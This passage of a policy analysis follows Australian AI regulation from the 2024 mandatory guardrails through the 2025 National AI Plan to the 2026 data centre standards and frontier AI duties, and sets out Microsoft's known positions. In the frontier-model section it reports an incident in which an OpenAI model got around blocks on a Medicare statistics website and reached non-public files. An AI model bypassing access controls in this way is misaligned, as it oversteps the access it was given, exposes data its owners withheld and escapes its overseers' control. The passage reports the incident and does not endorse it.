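AIIA asked for a narrow version of the framework option, based on principles "rather than explicit legislation", with the details left to standards. Unless a law required companies to follow those standards, AIIA's version could amount to another voluntary scheme.

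### Microsoft's place among the industry groups

Microsoft had links to all three industry associations. The evidence that it was a member in 2024 is clearest for BSA, which listed Microsoft as a member in an April 2024 filing and in its September 2025 submission. Microsoft was therefore very probably a member when BSA responded in October 2024.

Microsoft Australia was one of the 25 founding members of the Tech Council of Australia in 2021, so it was plausibly still a member in 2024, though this does not prove it. The evidence that Microsoft belonged to AIIA dates from before and after the consultation. Worrall once sat on AIIA's national board, according to techpartner.news' *Aussie IBM, Telstra, Dell, Lenovo execs join peak ICT body*. In 2026 Microsoft representatives sat on AIIA's councils for the Australian Capital Territory and New South Wales, which consist of members' representatives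 (AIIA's *ACT Council* and *NSW Council*).

Microsoft's membership of an industry group would be weak evidence of its own answers in any case. AIIA reports that 87 per cent of its members are small and medium Australian businesses, whose main worry about the guardrails may be the cost of compliance. A multinational with its own compliance staff could care more about consistency with foreign rules. According to the Tech Council of Australia's *Our Members*, the council asks members to support its policy priorities but also lets them vote on its positions. A company can lose a vote and remain a member. BSA's members include companies that build models and companies that mainly buy them, so they could reasonably disagree about who should carry which duty.

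Associations also change their emphasis. On 5 September 2024 AIIA (2024) urged the government to adopt the guardrails swiftly, with the aim of implementing them before the next election. Four weeks later, it warned in its submission against rushing into legislation. Anyone inferring Microsoft's view from AIIA's would reach a different answer depending on which document they read.

Newspaper reports do not supply the missing information. McGuire's *Australian AI Act* (2024), in the *Australian Financial Review*, reported that major banks and "the world's technology giants" wanted the government to avoid broad new AI laws, and gave National Australia Bank, Amazon and Atlassian as examples. Swan named Atlassian and the four big banks as opponents of a standalone Act, and did not mention Microsoft.

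## What became of the proposal and of Microsoft's position

The ten guardrails never became law. In December 2025 the government decided against a separate AI Act. In July 2026 it did promise binding rules, but for large data centres and AI training. In November it added duties for companies that develop the most advanced models. Microsoft welcomed the July announcement in general terms.

### How the guardrails lapsed

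The Senate committee reported on 26 November 2024, less than eight weeks after the consultation closed. Its thirteen recommendations included an AI Act and a list of high-risk uses, and also covered work, copyright and infrastructure. The committee wanted the definition of high-risk AI to include uses that affect people's rights at work, and developers to disclose and pay for the copyrighted works they train on. The government had decided against the main recommendation by the time it replied to the committee in 2026.

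Tim Ayres replaced Husic as the responsible minister in May 2025. In August the Productivity Commission advised the government to pause work on the mandatory guardrails until it had reviewed the gaps in existing law. In October the National AI Centre, part of the industry department, published its *Guidance for AI Adoption*, which is also voluntary. To make the advice simpler to follow, the centre condensed the voluntary standard's ten guardrails into six practices: deciding who is accountable, understanding impacts, managing risks, sharing essential information, testing and monitoring, and keeping humans in control.

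The National AI Plan followed in December 2025. In it, the government chose to rely on existing laws and regulators, with help from a new AI Safety Institute that Ayres (2025) had announced shortly before. According to the plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the institute would test AI systems, share information about risks and give regulators independent advice. In the same chapter, the government said it aimed for a regulatory environment that gives business certainty and "responds quickly to new challenges". Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* put the institute's funding at $29.9 million.

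That promise is hard to reconcile with the department's 2024 warning that waiting for a harm to become foreseeable may mean acting too late. The institute partly addressed this concern because it could spot some dangers early, but it could only advise regulators, whose powers had not changed. The plan was closest to the domain-specific option, but it included no commitment to write the guardrails into any particular law.

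Microsoft's known comment from this period came from Mark Anderson, Microsoft Australia's national security officer. He said independent and expert advice would be critical to creating effective AI rules, as reported in The Queenslander's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*. Both supporters and opponents of an AI Act could agree with that.

### The speech of July 2026

On 15 July 2026 the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that the government would legislate Australian Standards for AI. He also set up an Office of AI in his department to coordinate their design. The standards would start from expectations for large data centres that the government had published in March. These expectations were non-binding, according to Telecompaper's *Australian government to introduce mandatory national standards for AI data centres*, and the standards would replace them.

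In the speech, Albanese, in *AI in Australia's interests*, described these obligations for large data centres:

- **Electricity:** they would underwrite new power supply, pay their full share of grid connection and put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out.
- **Water:** they would minimise their use and pay for any extra infrastructure they need.
- **Location:** governments would set rules on where companies can build, so that data centres do not compete with housing.

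He also promised that no company could use Australian books, music, art or news to train AI without the artist's control, including control over the price. *AI in Australia's interests*, the accompanying media release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, describes the result as a consistent regulatory framework "for large data centres and AI training". It lists safety among the requirements but gives no details.

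Albanese wanted to act mainly because he thought Australia had bargaining power. AI needs land, energy and computing power, so Australia could set terms, but only before companies had built what they wanted. He compared this with social media, which he thought governments had regulated a decade too late. He said that ministers had so far dealt with AI issue by issue and sector by sector, and that it now needed coordination, as civil aviation had in the 1920s. But he did not want to legislate for "every possible eventuality or risk", because that could drive investment away.

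The bargaining argument works well for data centres, because a company that wants to build in Australia has to accept Australian conditions and can't easily move the building afterwards. It works less well for the harms that the guardrails addressed. An employer in Sydney can screen applicants with a model that runs on servers in another country, where Australian rules about power and water would not apply.

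The law firm White & Case read the speech as a reversal of the voluntary approach, writing in its *Australian AI Update* that the government had concluded that AI "requires purpose-built regulation". The firm was right that the government had moved from expectations to statute, but its description of what would be regulated is less accurate, because most of the specific duties in the speech concerned buildings and their supply of electricity and water.

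For consumers, the government continued to regulate sector by sector. On 20 July it published five safety priorities, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). They include further privacy reform and a digital duty of care, which would require AI companies to build in safety and address potential harm proactively. The Attorney-General's Department also listed AI safety at work and possible changes to consumer law, and assigned each to a minister. The domain-specific option would have worked in roughly this way, but with the same ten duties in each law instead of a different set.

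### From data centres to frontier models

Albanese had planned to seek the agreement of state and territory leaders at National Cabinet in August. *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW* (Mills, 2026) mentioned a National Cabinet decision that month. Consultation on the standards then ran from 18 September to 9 October, a week shorter than the consultation on the guardrails. Most of the topics in *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* (2026), from the Prime Minister's department (PM&C), were about data centres: energy, water, communities, skills, and the size at which the rules should start to apply.

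The government proposed to cover data centres of 30 megawatts or more, with a second tier at 100 megawatts. The consultation paper, PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), proposes conditions for AI training on security and safety, local skills and research, and support for creative workers. According to Neely's *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (2026), the safety conditions for training frontier models included incident reporting. Conditions on training in Australia would not apply to a company that trained its models elsewhere and sold them to Australians.

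An incident involving OpenAI drew attention to that gap. On 18 June 2026, one of the company's models was researching public spending on medicines when it got around blocks on a Medicare statistics website and reached non-public files. The government learned of it only in September. Albanese said the model had obtained no personal details, and the defence minister, Richard Marles, said the data was aggregated and had since become public.

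The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which Parliament set up in August, wrote to Albanese with early advice on 12 October. Its recommendations included having independent experts work inside leading AI companies and report safety findings and incidents, and giving security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training in Australia. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the committee that the company would support mandatory reporting of similar incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

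On 10 November the government announced six duties for frontier AI companies, which it defined as developers of the most technologically advanced models. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), these companies would have to:

1. maintain security controls during development and deployment;
2. manage serious risks from their models;
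3. allow independent evaluations;
4. report incidents quickly;
5. publish their safety and security frameworks;
6. comply with updated standards as the technology changes.

Albanese said the duties would apply to all frontier companies that want to operate in Australia, as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026). Control over market access gives the government leverage over foreign developers that control over land and electricity does not. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties" and that the AI Safety Institute would assess the models. This proposal to give the institute a role in enforcement came less than a year after the National AI Plan.

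The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the incident. One was to consider creating a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from engaging in harmful conduct. The government has therefore committed only to considering the offence.

The Joint Select Committee's final report followed later in November, with more than 40 recommendations. The committee supported an AI safety regulator, payment for creators whose work trains AI models, and earlier consultation with workers, before employers introduce AI, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It also backed frontier AI training in Australia, with conditions, and wanted some computing capacity reserved for domestic use (Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*).

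By early December 2026 none of this was law. The government expected to legislate the standards early in 2027. It had set no date for the bill on frontier companies, although it had presented those companies' duties as part of the standards.

### How the standards differ from the guardrails

| | Guardrails (2024) | Data centre and training rules (July to September 2026) | Frontier duties (November 2026) |
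|---|---|---|---|
| Who would have duties | Developers and deployers | Large data centres; companies training AI in Australia | Developers of the most advanced models |
| What brings them in | Risky uses, or any general-purpose model | Size of the data centre, or training in Australia | How advanced the model is |
| Main duties | Risk management, testing, oversight, notice, complaints, records | Energy, water, communities, skills, creators' rights, safety during training | Security, risk management, evaluation, incident reports, published frameworks |
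| Outside check | Conformity assessment before release, by an assessor not yet chosen | A streamlined process for verifying compliance | Evaluation by the AI Safety Institute |
| Legal form | Three options, none preferred | National legislation | National legislation and a new regulator |

The frontier duties are the closest to the guardrails. Both include risk management, security and published governance documents. Under the guardrails, deployers would have reported incidents to the developer, whereas under the 2026 plan developers would report them to the government. Independent evaluation resembles the guardrails' conformity assessment, but the government announced only that companies must allow it, not that a model must pass before release or that a company would receive a certificate.

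The guardrails on human oversight, notice and complaints have no counterpart among the six duties. The new plan also leaves out deployers.

In the earlier example of a bank that ranks job applicants, OpenAI would now have duties and the bank would have none. The domain-specific option might have done the opposite. OpenAI would have to manage serious risks from its model, but the government may not count one bank's tool ranking women below equally qualified men as such a risk, so the gap in testing remains.

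Some protection for applicants would come from privacy law. From 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must disclose in their privacy policies that they use a computer program to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. According to Neely, human review of the output does not exempt a decision under the privacy regulator's guidance. So the bank could not avoid disclosure by having its recruiters read every application. But a rejected applicant would not learn from the privacy policy why the tool ranked them low.

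As a large builder of data centres, Microsoft would have direct obligations on power and water, which the guardrails did not include. Hosting OpenAI's models would probably not make it a frontier company, because the definition covers developers. But Microsoft also trains its own models, and it would have the six duties if the government counted any of them among the most advanced.

### Microsoft's response

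Microsoft responded on the day of Albanese's speech. In *A blueprint for Australia's success in the AI era*, Livesey, Microsoft's president for Australia and New Zealand, wrote that the company strongly supported the ambition behind the speech and that "a single national framework is the right way" to spread the benefits of AI. She argued that central coordination would let business leaders decide faster, assure Australians that standards were consistent, and help the country keep pace with the technology.

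Albanese had used almost the same phrase to describe bringing together rules on location, energy and water, which several levels of government share. Livesey was endorsing that plan, not the framework option of 2024. Her reasons all concern coordination and would apply equally whether the duties inside the framework were strict or lenient.

She came closest to specific duties on data centres. In April Microsoft had committed A$25 billion to digital infrastructure in Australia by the end of 2029, its largest investment in the country. As part of this, it signed a memorandum of understanding with the government and agreed to follow the March expectations, which include supporting the energy transition, using water responsibly and investing in local skills and jobs. Microsoft had therefore accepted the general aims of the standards before Albanese proposed to make them law.

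The legal duties would be more specific, and Livesey did not say whether Microsoft supported them. She wrote that Microsoft had matched all the electricity it used worldwide with renewable energy in the previous year. A company can do that while its Australian data centres take more from the local grid than they put in, which the proposed rule would forbid. Microsoft's agreement to buy power from the Walla Walla solar farm in New South Wales is more relevant, but she did not compare the farm's output with what the company's Australian data centres use. Her figure for water was also global.

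On copyright she was more reserved than Albanese. She recognised the protections that journalists and artists "are due", but saw "scope for innovative approaches". Her example was an agreement with the publisher Nine that lets Microsoft's Copilot assistant draw on Nine's journalism, using short extracts, with attribution and payment. The agreement shows that Microsoft will pay for some uses of news, but Albanese's promise was about training, and she did not say whether artists should be able to refuse to have their work used for that.

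All this came before the government disclosed the Medicare incident and announced the six duties, so it can't be read as support for those duties. The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026), a preview of the Joint Select Committee's hearing on 6 October, later reported that Microsoft and Google would argue that over-regulation could make Australia unattractive to investors and cause it to miss out on productivity gains. The article attributed two further points only to Google, which wanted sector-by-sector regulation and warned against Australia acting alone. Microsoft's praise for a single national framework is a reason not to assume it shared Google's preference for sector-by-sector regulation.

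Microsoft could want both a single set of rules and light rules without contradiction, and that position is close to Dennett's evidence to the House committee in 2023. Livesey differed in emphasis, welcoming a plan for mandatory standards without asking, as Dennett had, for self-regulation or co-regulation first. But data centres had just had a voluntary stage under the March expectations, so even this may not be a change of view.

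There is also no evidence that Microsoft shaped any of these decisions. Livesey's post includes a photograph of her and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, with Albanese, Ayres and Charlton. It shows that the company had access to the government, but not what anyone asked for or obtained.

Her post would not show whether Microsoft departed from its 2024 filing, even if the filing were found, because she did not discuss which general-purpose models the law should cover, how developers and deployers should share duties, or who should check compliance.
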